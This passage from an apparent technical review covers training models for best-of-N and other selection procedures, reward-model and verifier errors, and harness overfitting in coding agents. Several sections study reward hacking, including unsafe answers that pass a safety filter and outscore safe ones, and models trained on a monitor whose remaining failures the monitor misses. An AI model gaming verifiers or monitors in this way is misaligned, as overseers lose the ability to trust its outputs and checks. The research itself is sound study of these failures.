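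In experiments by Huang and colleagues with 8,192 answers per question, the results depended on the reward model. With the weakest one, best-of-N lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6% relative to single answers, while pessimistic sampling raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimistic sampling by 12.4%. The comparison gives pessimistic sampling an advantage, because it used the best β while N stayed fixed.

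### Unsafe answers that pass a filter

Some systems first discard answers that a safety model rejects, then choose the remaining answer with the highest reward. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) separates two causes of failure. The filter lets some unsafe answers through (contamination), and the reward model may score them higher than the safe ones (amplification).

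The system can fail even when both models have excellent average accuracy. If 1% of samples are unsafe answers that pass the filter and outscore every safe one, like the persuasive errors above, then with 500 samples the system returns an unsafe answer 99% of the time. More generally, it almost always returns an unsafe answer for large enough N if very high rewards become much more common among accepted unsafe answers than among safe ones.

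Wachi and colleagues tested the pipeline on 714 harmful or adversarial prompts with a 7B Qwen model. With one reward model, the share of returned answers that a separate classifier judged unsafe rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With another reward model, it fell to 6.8%. Both runs used the same candidates and filter, so the ranking caused the difference. With the second reward model, a pessimistic version gave 8.7%, which was less safe than taking the top answer. Pessimism limits how much the selection can amplify the filter's errors, but it also limits the benefit of a reward model that ranks safe answers higher.

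### Improving the selector

Another form of pessimism lowers the scores of unusual answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. A poor prediction suggests an answer is unlike those the reward model can judge reliably, so the answer loses points. This may also penalise correct answers that are original. In robotics, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports only a modest benefit from choosing randomly among high-scoring actions, and no single amount of randomness was best for every type of error.

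Ensembles use several selectors and accept an answer only if the selectors agree. Suppose two verifiers each overrate 1% of answers and the system uses the lower score. If their errors are independent, both overrate the same answer once in 10,000 samples, and best-of-100 accuracy rises from 37% with one verifier to 99% with both. If half of each verifier's errors are shared, accuracy reaches only 61%. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges gave about as much information as only two independent votes.

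A developer can also retrain the selector as the policy changes. This is often necessary because a verifier's error rate on old answers may not apply to new ones. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing them became stronger. But retraining can also reinforce a reward model's mistakes when it uses feedback on the policy's low-quality, high-scoring answers, as Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. To prevent this, they add a term to the policy's objective that accounts for the policy's influence on the next reward model.

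Retraining works best with information that doesn't come from the selector. Moya and colleagues prove that no training record, however detailed, is enough to identify which accepted answers are wrong, because the verifier would give the same rewards and training would proceed the same way if those answers were right. Independent checks can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the digit experiment, checking a random quarter of the accepted answers and training against the errors found raised final accuracy from 2.2% to 95.2%. Checks will probably help less in tasks where the errors are more varied and the people checking sometimes make mistakes.

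### Why a check used in training is weaker evidence

Suppose an answer passes the check in the example if it scores at least 0.9. Before training, every correct answer passes and only one wrong answer in 70 does, so a pass raises the probability that an answer is correct from 30% to 97%. Then suppose training on the check removes all the plain errors and leaves correct answers and persuasive errors in their original ratio of 30 to 1. The model is now right 97% of the time, but every answer passes, so passing is no longer evidence that a particular answer is correct.

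A high pass rate also can't distinguish this model from a bad one. The digit model had a pass rate of 99.4% but was right 2.2% of the time. Training on a safety monitor's verdicts can likewise leave a model whose remaining failures are mostly ones the monitor misses.

The method of Chow and colleagues is a partial exception. If the reward comes from the true outcome and the verifier is used only for selection, training removes persuasive errors first. If these fell to 0.1% of all answers, only one wrong answer in 700 would pass, so the verifier would become more informative about this model. But this requires an outcome measure that doesn't share the verifier's mistakes, and if that measure has errors of its own, it can't then provide independent evidence of the model's quality.

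The usual safeguard is a *held-out selector*, which plays no part in training. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends scoring behaviour with both the training verifier and a panel of verifiers that the policy never encountered. It also warns that if a verifier's agreement with known outcomes is measured before any policy has optimised against it, the result overstates the verifier's value for training.

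Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues used a panel of this kind in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 7B Qwen model on medical and science questions, using a verifier to check each answer against a list of criteria. Three stronger models from different companies then judged the same answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the training verifier, all three judges rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% at the end. With a stronger verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker verifier reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although its training reward was still rising.

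A held-out selector can make the same mistakes as the training selector. Even with the stronger verifier, judges who used the list of criteria preferred the trained model, while judges who compared overall quality without the list preferred the original. The trained model had become more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the criteria mostly rewarded completeness. A held-out selector also stops being independent if the developer keeps using it to make choices. Picking the saved version with the highest held-out score out of twenty is a best-of-20 selection, so the final evaluation needs another check.

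## What happens when the selection changes after training?

A developer may train a model for 64 attempts and later offer a cheaper service that makes only one. A delivery company may train a cost predictor for trips from one depot and then open another. In both cases the model stays the same, but the procedure that uses its outputs changes. Some models then do worse than they would have without training for selection, while others keep their advantage.

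### A different number of attempts

The table compares models under procedures they were not trained for. Higher scores are better in every row. The learned-verifier result comes from Chow and colleagues, the dialogue result from Balashankar and colleagues, and the rest from Ousherovitch and Tewari. In most rows, the comparison model had ordinary training. In the verifier row it is the untrained model, and in the dialogue row the comparison is with several other alignment methods.

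| Task | Trained for | Tested with | Comparison model | Selection-aware model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, supervised | pass@64 | one attempt | 15.8% | 13.5% |
| MATH, supervised | pass@64 | pass@4 | 29.6% | 28.5% |
| MATH, supervised | pass@4 | pass@64 | 59.8% | 63.8% |
| MATH, supervised | majority vote of 16 | one answer | 21.9% | 22.4% |
| MATH, supervised | majority vote of 16 | majority vote of 64 | 23.9% | 26.2% |
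| MATH, reinforcement learning | majority vote of 4 | majority vote of 16 | 19.2% | 23.0% |
| Proteins that must match an input | best-of-2, 4 or 8 | one sample | 7.3 | 5.4–5.8 |
| Proteins that must match an input | best-of-2, 4 or 8 | best-of-32 | 8.9 | 9.9–10.0 |
| Proteins without an input | best-of-2, 4 or 8 | one sample | 3.2 | 8.0–9.8 |
| MATH, learned verifier | best-of-32 | one answer | 22% | 26% |
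| Helpful dialogue | best-of-4 | best-of-2 and best-of-32 | lower | higher |

Training for pass@64 instead of single answers lowers accuracy at one attempt by 2.3 points. Accuracy falls steadily, from 15.8% to 15.2%, 14.5% and 13.5%, as the training objective moves from single answers to pass@4, pass@16 and pass@64. Each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, but the steady decline makes chance a less likely explanation. The pass@64 model is still behind at four attempts and pulls ahead at eight. If a service made one attempt on some problems and 64 on the rest, this model would solve more problems overall unless more than 77% of the problems got only one attempt.

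The N used in training doesn't have to match the N used afterward exactly. At 64 attempts, training for pass@64 gained 7.8 points over ordinary training, training for pass@16 gained 6.4, and training for pass@4 gained 4.0. With majority vote, the model trained for 16 votes beat the model trained for 64 at every number of votes, including 64 (26.2% against 24.9%), though these differences are small compared with the standard errors of about two points. Ousherovitch and Tewari suggest that gradients become noisier as the number of votes grows, and that they may have chosen a better winning threshold for 16 votes than for 64.

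The protein experiments used ProtGPT2, a language model that generates protein sequences. In the task without an input, the reward depends on hydrophobicity, the degree to which a protein repels water. The reward has a low peak at a hydrophobicity of about 0.35, a heavily penalised region around 0.50, and a narrow, much higher peak near 0.75. The three best-of-N models beat the ordinary model at every number of samples from 1 to 64.

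In the other task, the model reads a protein and has to write one with the opposite hydrophobicity, so an input at 0.3 calls for an output at 0.7. The best-of-N models do clearly worse than the ordinary model with one sample, about as well with two, and better from four onwards. Ousherovitch and Tewari call the loss at one sample a "search tax". The best-of-2 model had this loss but gained nothing with two samples, the number it was trained for, where it scored 7.64 and the ordinary model scored 7.70.

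### Other verifiers, temperatures and stopping rules

Chow and colleagues trained a model for use with a learned verifier that picks the best of 32 answers. It beat the same model without this training whenever the verifier chose from any number of answers from 1 to 32. It also did better at sampling temperatures of 0.1 and 1.5, although it was trained only at 1.0.

With a better verifier, both the trained and untrained models would be more accurate, but the trained model would lose much of this advantage. Its pass@32, which is its best-of-32 accuracy with a perfect verifier, was hardly better than the untrained model's.

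One of their results suggests that the number of samples per problem in training can matter a lot. Training on the true outcome with 32 samples per problem produced the pass@32 of 67.0% reported earlier. With 16 samples, the same method reached only 58%, slightly below the untrained model's 60.0%. Random variation between training runs may account for part of the difference. Ousherovitch and Tewari's pass@16 model did well at 64 attempts, so a moderate mismatch in N doesn't always do this much harm.

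In alignment experiments on helpful dialogue, Balashankar and colleagues tested two transformed rewards using best-of-N with N = 2, 4 and 32. As their theory predicted, exp(5u) was better for best-of-2 and exp(10u) for best-of-4. Both beat the alternative methods at all three values of N, so choosing the worse one would have reduced the gain but not eliminated it.

None of these tests used single answers, where the theory predicts a loss from both transformations. Such a loss can disappear with just one more answer, as it does for the two invented policies from the section on alignment. The top-tenth policy's win rate against the reference model is 5.3 points below the best-of-2 policy's with single answers, but 1.5 points above it with two answers each.

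Balashankar and colleagues also tried *rewind-and-repeat*, which draws answers until one scores above the reference model's 85th percentile or it has drawn 32. Exponential transformations again beat the alternatives, because both procedures benefit from more frequent excellent answers. Ignoring the limit of 32, the reference model needs 6.7 attempts on average to pass the threshold, the best-of-2 policy 3.6, and the top-tenth policy 2.7. Switching to a procedure that picks bad answers, such as worst-of-N, is a much bigger change, and there the top-tenth policy did worse than the best-of-2 policy.

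### When does training for search make single answers worse?

If ordinary training found the best single-answer policy the model could represent, no other method could beat it at N = 1 on the same reward. When a best-of-N model does beat it, ordinary training must have missed a better policy. A plausible explanation for the mixed results is that best-of-N training has two effects. It helps the model discover better answers, which is useful at every N, and it makes the model take more risks, which is useful only if a selector can discard the failures. This explanation is an inference, since none of the experiments separates the two effects.

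The protein task without an input fits the first effect. Suppose a model at the low peak always scores 3, while an alternative policy scores 12 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The alternative averages 1.2, so ordinary training would move away from it. But the best of eight samples from it averages 6.8, so best-of-8 training would favour it. Further training can then make the high scores more common, until the average is better too. With N = 8, Ousherovitch and Tewari's method gives a weight of 5.6 to a sample at the 95th percentile of its batch and 0.06 to one at the median. A few successes can therefore move the model across the penalised region despite many failures.

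The ordinary model's best of 64 samples averaged 11.4, close to the maximum of about 12.2, so it was already producing good proteins occasionally. Longer training or more exploration might have made them common. Its low score at N = 1 may be due more to how it was optimised than to the single-answer objective.

The task with an input looks more like risk-taking. Suppose the right hydrophobicity is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, the model can't predict which, and the reward is 10 minus 100 times the squared error. A model that always answers 0.5 scores 6. One that picks 0.3 or 0.7 at random scores 10 half the time and −6 otherwise, for an average of 2. Taking the best of two samples raises that average to 6, the same as always answering 0.5, and taking the best of four raises it to 9. The experiment has the same pattern, with a loss at one sample, a tie at two and a gain at four. A model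 that could predict the right value from the input would score 10 however many samples were drawn, so the trade-off depends on what the model has failed to learn.

Supervised training for pass@N also fits this account. It uses a fixed set of example answers, so it can't discover better ones by sampling, and it did reduce performance at one attempt.

Chow and colleagues attribute their gain at N = 1 to exploration, because training with 32 samples exposes the model to a wider range of answers. However, the rise from 22% to 26% is relative to a model without this training, so it doesn't show that best-of-32 training improves single answers more than ordinary reinforcement learning on the true outcome would have. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of samples and the same reward, then compare their single answers.

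### When the constraints change

When a predictor feeds an optimiser, the procedure changes if the set of possible decisions changes. Lee and colleagues trained predictors for the shortest-path, knapsack and portfolio problems described earlier, then changed the constraints without retraining the predictors.

They describe the shortest-path change as swapping the start and the destination. In the detailed setup, the new route actually joins the other two corners of the grid, from bottom left to top right, and the vertical roads run in the opposite direction. The table shows the results at degree 8, the hardest setting for the linear predictor:

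| Method | Mean squared prediction error | Regret on the training route | Regret on the new route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error | 4.59 | 15.4% | 14.0% |
| PEAR | 5.23 | 4.2% | 21.4% |
| PFYL | 5.64 | 5.2% | 32.3% |
| DBB | 5.65 | 14.8% | 31.1% |
| SPO+ | 6.24 | 4.4% | 43.4% |
| LAVA | 7.89 | 6.2% | 123.4% |

Squared-error training was the worst method on the old route and the best on the new one. LAVA's routes cost more than twice as much as the cheapest ones. PEAR held up best among the decision-focused methods, but its regret rose fivefold and varied by about nine points between seeds. On the new route, the methods ranked almost exactly the same by regret as by prediction error.

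The result at degree 2 is more worrying, because a linear predictor can fit those costs almost perfectly. On the training route, SPO+ had only 0.015 percentage points lower regret than squared error. On the new route, its regret was 9.4%, while squared error stayed at 0.14%. PEAR had a regret of 0.32% on the new route, much lower than SPO+.

The knapsack results are different. Lee and colleagues varied the capacity, given here as a share of the items' total weight. The regrets at degree 8 were:

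| Method | Capacity 0.3 | Capacity 0.5 (training) | Capacity 0.7 | Capacity 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error | 4.25% | 2.29% | 2.04% | 2.73% |
| SPO+ | 1.98% | 0.76% | 1.19% | 3.07% |
| PFYL | 2.66% | 1.06% | 1.26% | 3.31% |
| DBB | 2.16% | 1.08% | 1.85% | 4.26% |
| LAVA | 7.20% | 1.35% | 1.54% | 5.40% |
| PEAR | 1.63% | 0.44% | 0.55% | 1.23% |

When the capacity shrinks to 0.3, the regret of squared error rises by 2.0 percentage points, more than that of any other method except LAVA. Its proportional rise is the smallest, because its regret was so high to begin with. Most decision-focused methods still have lower regret than squared error at this capacity. At 0.9, however, squared error has lower regret than every decision-focused method except PEAR.

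Training allowed only portfolios with no negative holdings, but the portfolio test also allowed short-selling, which means betting that a share will fall. Squared error did worst of the four methods under the training constraints but best when short-selling was allowed. With short positions of up to 10% of the portfolio's value in any one share, regret was 119.9% for squared error, 124.1% for PEAR, 129.3% for the OptNet layer and 129.8% for cvxpylayers. With a limit of 100%, the figures were 138.3%, 153.4%, 162.4% and 167.6%. Ranking the methods by prediction error, from smallest to largest, gives the same order.

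### Errors that training never corrected

Lee and colleagues' formula explains most of these failures. The regret gradient omits the part of the prediction error that can't affect the decision, so training doesn't target that part as long as the same constraints bind. When different constraints bind, some of that error starts to affect the decision.

The freight example from the section on optimisers shows this on a small scale. If the true road costs are 1 and 0.8 and the model predicts 11 and 10.8, the dispatcher still splits the load optimally between the two roads. Then a ferry opens, with the same congestion rule and a known cost of 3. Both roads now look more expensive than the ferry, so the dispatcher sends everything by ferry. The total cost is 3.5, but splitting the load between the roads would have cost 1.14.

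On the grid, the errors can be harder to see. Suppose a model overestimates both roads into a crossing by 5 and underestimates both roads out of it by 5. Every route through the crossing uses one road in and one road out, so the errors cancel. They don't affect the SPO+ subgradient either, because it compares two routes and neither changes. When the vertical roads reverse, one road in and one road out swap roles. If the planner uses the same predictions in both directions, a route that arrives from the left and leaves upwards is now overestimated by 10, and one that arrives from below and turns right is underestimated by 10.

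The new routes also start and end in corners that the old routes rarely used. Only one of the 70 old routes passes through the bottom left corner, and only one through the top right. During training, the predicted costs of the roads there usually only had to be high enough to keep the planner away. Every new route must use some of these roads, so their actual costs now matter.

The knapsack problem keeps more of its structure when the capacity changes. Lee and colleagues point out that its decisions depend mainly on how the items rank. A planner that can take fractions of items fills the knapsack in order of value per unit of weight, and changing the capacity only changes where it stops. So an error that raises every item's value per unit of weight equally is harmless at any capacity that forces a choice. This would explain why PEAR had the lowest regret at all four capacities at degree 8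 despite the second-largest prediction error.

Ranking mistakes that did no harm in training can still affect decisions when the capacity changes. Suppose four items of equal weight are worth 10, 8, 3 and 1, and the model predicts 6, 7, 2 and 1. If there is room for two items during training, the planner picks the right pair, so regret is zero and training on it doesn't change the predictions. If there is later room for only one, the planner picks the item worth 8 instead of the one worth 10. The further the capacity moves from its training value, the more the decision depends on parts of the ranking that training didn't correct. This fits the poor results of most decision-focused methods at 0.9.

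Similarly, an investor who can't short-sell needs to know only whether a share is bad enough to avoid. Once the investor can bet against the share, they also need to know how bad it is.

PEAR may hold up better because it adds back a little of the removed error component, which should limit some of the neglected errors. Lee and colleagues varied the size of this addition only under the training constraints, so their experiments don't test this explanation.

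Training for pass@N similarly leaves errors uncorrected. In supervised training for pass@64, a problem that the model solves 10% of the time has less than a hundredth of its usual weight. Training therefore does little to raise that 10%, and the model will fail nine times in ten on such a problem when a user gets only one attempt.

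## Should agents be trained inside the harness that will run them?

An agent's harness, the software around the model, is the part of the procedure most likely to change after training. A company may train a coding agent in its own harness and then sell access to customers who use other ones. Training in a single harness can greatly improve a model in that harness but leave it no better, or even much worse, in others. Training in several harnesses prevents most of this damage, but it doesn't reliably prepare a model for a harness it has never used.

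### What a harness fixes

A harness determines the format of tool calls. To list the files in a folder, a model may have to write a structured function call in one harness, a shell command inside a code block in another, and text between tags in a third. If the model uses the wrong format, the call doesn't run, even if the model chose the right action.

The harness also controls what the model sees. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) writes the model's input as c(s), where s is the full state of the task and c is the harness's rule for turning that state into text. One harness may include the whole history. Another may keep only recent steps or replace old ones with a summary, and the model can't respond to an error message that this removes.

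The control loop sets the order of events. The simplest loop, ReAct, cycles through reasoning, an action and its result. More elaborate loops also tell the model when to write a plan or review its work. Stopping rules end the run, for example after 50 steps. In *Orchard*'s browser harness (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the agent can deliver its answer only by calling a tool named "done", so a correct answer written anywhere else is lost.

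Even occasional errors in using the interface can end many long runs. The programming runs in Orchard's training data average about 48 turns. If one invalid call ends the run, an agent that writes valid calls 99% of the time completes 48 turns in 62% of runs. At 95%, it completes them in 9% of runs. A harness that returns an error message and lets the model try again loses fewer runs, but the retries use tokens and steps.

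### Running the harness instead of differentiating it

Like the argmax, most of what a harness does has no useful derivative, since it parses text, runs commands and deletes old messages. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning, which only has to run the harness. Let a_t be what the model writes at turn t, c_t the context it sees, and H the probability that the harness and the environment produce the next context. The probability of a whole run τ is

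P(τ) = ∏ₜ π(a_t | c_t) · H(c_{t+1} | everything so far)

The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and H drops out of the gradient because it doesn't depend on the model's parameters:

∇E[R(τ)] = E[R(τ) · Σₜ ∇log π(a_t | c_t)]

The trainer needs the model's outputs, the contexts that preceded them and the final reward, such as whether the tests pass. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) describes a server between the model and the harness that records each run and passes it to the trainer, so the team can attach any harness without exposing how it works inside.

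Faults in the surrounding software affect training. In an early audit, about 16% of runs contained at least one failure of the *sandbox*, the isolated computer in which the agent works. Some of these failures flipped the reward, because wrong system settings corrupted the verifier's verdict on 6–7% of samples. The team first blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort tuning it. Repairing the sandbox brought the error rate below 2% and made training collapses about ten times rarer.

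Harnesses also exchange text with the model, but training uses tokens. Converting the text back into tokens may produce different tokens from the ones the model generated. The KwaiKAT Team found such mismatches in about 40% of samples from runs of about 200 turns, and removed them by bypassing the usual chat interface.

Running a harness thousands of times is also expensive. Peng and colleagues estimate that running 128 sandboxes in parallel for ten days costs about $7,100 from two commercial services. Their own system costs about $3,400 on rented cloud machines, or $670 on spare capacity that the cloud provider can withdraw at any time.

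### Models that work in only one harness

Peng and colleagues measured harness dependence by training the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in two ways. A stronger model, MiniMax-M2.5, had solved programming tasks in two harnesses: mini-swe-agent, which offers a minimal set of tools, and OpenHands, which has a richer one. One copy of the Qwen model learned from about 12,000 successful runs in mini-swe-agent, and the other from about 12,000 in OpenHands. The training method was otherwise identical. The table shows the share of tasks each copy solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues checked by people:

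| Training harness | Tested in mini-swe-agent | Tested in OpenHands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| mini-swe-agent | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| OpenHands | 28.0% | 53.5% |

When the harness changed, the first copy's score fell 39 percentage points and the second's fell about 25. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance can't explain the drops. The Qwen model solved 22.0% of the tasks in OpenHands before any of this training, so the 12,000 demonstrations in mini-swe-agent did not improve its score there. The model had co-adapted to its harness, much as a policy can co-adapt to the verifier that scores it.

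This experiment used only supervised fine-tuning. Tests of other open models suggest that the problem is common, although those models differ in more than their harnesses. Scale-SWE produced malformed tool calls in both unfamiliar harnesses that Peng and colleagues tried. OpenSWE-32B, which had a published score of 62.4%, solved 54.9% of the tasks in mini-swe-agent and 3.6% in Kimi-CLI.

The full Orchard model, trained on runs from both mini-swe-agent and OpenHands, solved 64.3% of tasks in mini-swe-agent, 62.1% in OpenHands, and 45.0% in Kimi-CLI, which was new to it. It also learned from two teachers and 107,000 runs, so the second harness may not be the only reason it transferred better. A model can even do better in a new harness than in its old one. A personal-assistant model from the same project solved 59.6% of tasks at least once in three attempts, and 73.9% after it was moved to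 ZeroClaw, a stronger harness.

The KwaiKAT Team describes three forms of harness overfitting:

- In format overfitting, the model gets used to one way of writing tool calls, and many more of its calls become unreadable when the format changes.
- In context-structure overfitting, it relies on the order in which the harness presents the history, and its behaviour gets worse when that order changes.
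- In control-flow overfitting, it depends on the harness to tell it when to reflect or stop, and plans poorly without those prompts.

Unreadable calls are easy to detect, but the other forms are harder to notice because an agent whose calls are all valid may just look less capable. For example, OpenSWE-32B still produced valid output in the harnesses where its score fell.

### Similar success rates at very different costs

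*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, ICML 2026) found much smaller differences in success. It tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three harnesses (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK) on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates in any two harnesses differed by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was statistically significant. But tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

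The two studies are compatible because they tested different kinds of model. Vats and Golev used general models as released, while Peng and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of examples from a single harness. Both studies used MiniMax M2.5. As the teacher in Orchard, it produced thousands of successful runs in each harness, but a student trained on its runs in only one harness could barely use the other. Harness dependence therefore seems to come largely from narrow training. Practice with many harnesses would explain M2.5's flexibility, but neither study examines how MiniMax trained it.

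With 50 tasks, 8 percentage points is only four tasks, so Vats and Golev could easily have missed a moderate difference. A loss like the one from 57.9% to 19.0% would be about 19 tasks, which they would be very unlikely to miss.

Comparing only success rates can also hide a large part of what the harness does. An agent that recovers from every failed call may solve the same tasks as one that makes no mistakes, but use far more tokens. Vats and Golev found that each harness had its own typical failures, which were the same for both models. In OpenCode, for instance, agents tended to get stuck in idle loops or run out of time.

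Released models can still benefit from a better harness. Zhang and colleagues tested three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The simplest harness had no retries or verification, and the most elaborate one added both, along with compressed context and the ability to return to an earlier state. Moving from the simplest to the most elaborate raised scores by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while the best and worst models in any one harness differed by 2.5 to 5.0 points. The comparison favours finding a larger effect from the harness than from the model, because Zhang and colleagues chose models with similar abilities and built harnesses that differed in quality. It also measures how good the harnesses are, not whether a model has become dependent on one.

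### Training in many harnesses

The most direct remedy is to vary the harness during training. The KwaiKAT Team rewrites the tool names, argument conventions, output formats and prompts in the training data without changing what the tools do. The verifier uses test results, so it can score the same task in any version. The team also adds realistic faults, such as missing packages and truncated output, to teach the model to keep investigating after an error.

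Reinforcement learning then uses several complete harnesses. Mini-swe-agent supplies simple, uncompressed runs, while Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and OpenHands expose the model to more complicated tools and context that the harness has shortened or rearranged. The team argues that the number of harnesses matters less than whether they differ in useful ways, such as in call format, memory and control flow. The report's main benchmark results all come from Claude Code, one of the training harnesses, so they don't measure how well the model performs in an unfamiliar one.

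With several harnesses, a developer has to decide how much to use each. Wei, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessBandit*, choose one harness for each training step using two measurements:

- *Learnability* is the average size of the advantages in the batch. If all eight attempts at a task fail, every advantage is zero. If four succeed and each attempt is compared with the average of the other seven, every advantage is 0.57 or −0.57.
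- *Transferability* is the average cosine between the current gradient and recent gradients from the other harnesses. It is positive when an update for this harness would also help the others. To save memory, the method compares a sample of 65,536 gradient coordinates.

The scheduler takes the harnesses in turn for 30 steps. It then scores each harness by rescaling the two measurements and averaging them, and it favours harnesses with high scores. 15% of the time, it instead picks from all six with equal probability, so that none drops out of training.

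Wei and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 tasks in six harnesses. PinchBench tests new tasks in OpenClaw, one of the six, and ClawEval tests new tasks in an unfamiliar harness:

| Training | PinchBench, mean score | ClawEval, mean score | ClawEval, solved in all three attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.330 | 0.534 | 26.7% |
| Two harnesses, mixed batches | 0.493 | 0.490 | 19.9% |
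| Six harnesses, mixed batches | 0.331 | 0.510 | 21.7% |
| Six harnesses, HarnessBandit | 0.506 | 0.556 | 26.7% |

Mixing all six harnesses in each batch barely helped on PinchBench, while mixing only OpenClaw and Codex worked well. With a fixed budget of 150 steps, the larger mixture may have given the model too little practice in each harness. On ClawEval, both mixtures lowered the mean score, while HarnessBandit raised it slightly.

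It is less clear that the scheduler's choices caused the improvement. The scheduler used each harness between 21 and 32 times, close to the 25 of an equal split. Unlike the mixtures, HarnessBandit also uses a single harness per step, which alone could explain the gain. Comparing HarnessBandit with training that takes the six harnesses in turn would separate the two explanations. The results also seem to come from a single training run per method.

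*Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of coding agents, *What Does Multi-Harness RL Learn?* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which found that the choice of harness at evaluation affected performance more than the training method did. In that study, training with feedback from several harnesses did not improve transfer to a simple ReAct harness that the model had never used.

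### Task skill and interface skill

A model that fails in a new harness may not know how to solve the task, or it may know the solution and be unable to carry it out there. Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What vs. Learning How*, separate these two skills experimentally. They trained Qwen3-4B on successful runs by the larger Qwen3-32B, using one harness or three at a time. The table shows success rates on BFCL, a test of function calling over several turns, averaged over four training runs. The three harnesses differ mainly in how the model writes its calls:

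| Training harness | Native function calls | JSON text | Python calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44.6% | 33.5% | 28.2% |
| Native function calls | 53.8% | 0.1% | 14.2% |
| JSON text | 23.4% | 47.7% | 30.7% |
| Python calls | 31.5% | 33.8% | 47.7% |
| All three | 60.2% | 50.2% | 49.1% |

Training on native calls alone nearly eliminated the model's ability to use JSON. Training on all three formats avoided this and matched or beat each single-format model in its own harness, although it also used the combined examples from all three. In a fourth, unfamiliar harness, training on all three beat the worst single-format model on every benchmark, but it beat the untrained model on only two of the four.

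To find out what the specialists had lost, Lee and colleagues developed *harness rehearsal*. Each task's instructions contain the solution, so the model practises only the interface. For example, the model might have to list a folder's contents, take the first entry whose name doesn't start with a dot, and create a file with that name. On Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles, the model copies the given answer.

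They then chose a target harness for each benchmark and trained the model on real tasks in other harnesses, on rehearsal in the target harness, or on both. The table shows success in the target harness, which was native function calls for BFCL and the terminal harness Terminus-2 for the other benchmarks. MedAgentBench tasks involve patient records.

| Training | BFCL | MedAgentBench | Reasoning Gym |
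| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44.6% | 3.7% | 18.0% |
| Real tasks in other harnesses | 8.5% | 2.0% | 19.8% |
| Rehearsal only | 32.5% | 9.5% | 20.0% |
| Both | 58.8% | 34.4% | 37.0% |
| Real tasks in the target harness | 55.2% | 21.7% | 54.7% |

On BFCL, task training in other harnesses and rehearsal each lowered the model's score when used alone, but together they raised it by 14 points. The model must have learned something useful about the tasks from training in the other harnesses, but couldn't use it until it had practised the target interface. On Reasoning Gym, however, the combination still scored well below direct training in the target harness.

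Rehearsing only native function calls reduced JSON performance to zero, so a developer has to include the other formats in rehearsal too. Another limitation is that Lee and colleagues produced the rehearsal runs with a model that had already trained on real tasks in the target harness. For a new harness, a developer would first need another model that can operate it, although producing the runs only involves following explicit instructions, which is easier than solving the tasks.

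Reinforcement learning in a single harness did much less damage than supervised training. These are the success rates on MedAgentBench:

| Training | Benchmark's own harness | Terminus-2 | Native function calls | XML (never used in training) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.1% | 5.0% | 24.3% | 50.1% |
| Reinforcement learning in the benchmark's harness | 59.8% | 5.0% | 25.1% | 57.2% |
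| Supervised training in three harnesses | 68.3% | 27.3% | 56.4% | 71.8% |
| Supervised in three, then reinforcement learning in Terminus-2 | 70.9% | 53.1% | 66.9% | 69.5% |
| Supervised in three, then reinforcement learning in all three | 77.6% | 50.8% | 85.7% | 78.0% |

Supervised training in the benchmark's own harness reduced success with native function calls from 24.3% to 18.6%, but reinforcement learning in the same harness left it unchanged. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of things the model already does, while supervised training makes it imitate another model. Another possible reason is that the supervised loss in these experiments covered the harness's replies as well as the model's own words. That can't be the whole explanation, since Peng and colleagues left the replies out of their loss and still saw a collapse.

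The KwaiKAT Team's warning about overfitting in reinforcement learning need not contradict this result, because a model can overfit without getting worse elsewhere if its gains stay in the training harness. In the second row of the table, success rose by 24 points in the benchmark's own harness, did not change in Terminus-2, and rose by less than one point with native function calls. The difference between supervised training and reinforcement learning may also help explain why the performance of released models, which have usually had both, varies less between harnesses than that of Orchard's specialists.

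### Distilling the harness into the model

Another approach is to teach the model the behaviour that an elaborate harness produces, so that it depends less on that harness. This resembles distilling a search procedure into a policy. However, a specialised harness may have tools that a simpler one lacks, and a model trained to copy its runs will try to call those tools even when they are unavailable.

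Harness-Zero avoids this by translating the guidance into actions that are possible in the simple harness:

1. Another model improves a specialised harness over three rounds by studying failures on training tasks.
2. An automated process rewrites the harness as private guidance for a reviewer. For example, code that blocks a risky action becomes a warning to the reviewer.
3. The student model works in a simple harness with a single command-line tool. Before each of its responses takes effect, the reviewer either accepts it or makes the smallest correction that follows the guidance.
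4. Supervised fine-tuning trains the student on the accepted and corrected responses, without the reviewer's private comments.
5. The student then works in the simple harness alone.

Ye and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to review a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model. They tested it on spreadsheet tasks, on AppWorld (a simulation of everyday apps) and on predicting the ingredients of chemical reactions:

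| System | Spreadsheets | AppWorld | Chemistry | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
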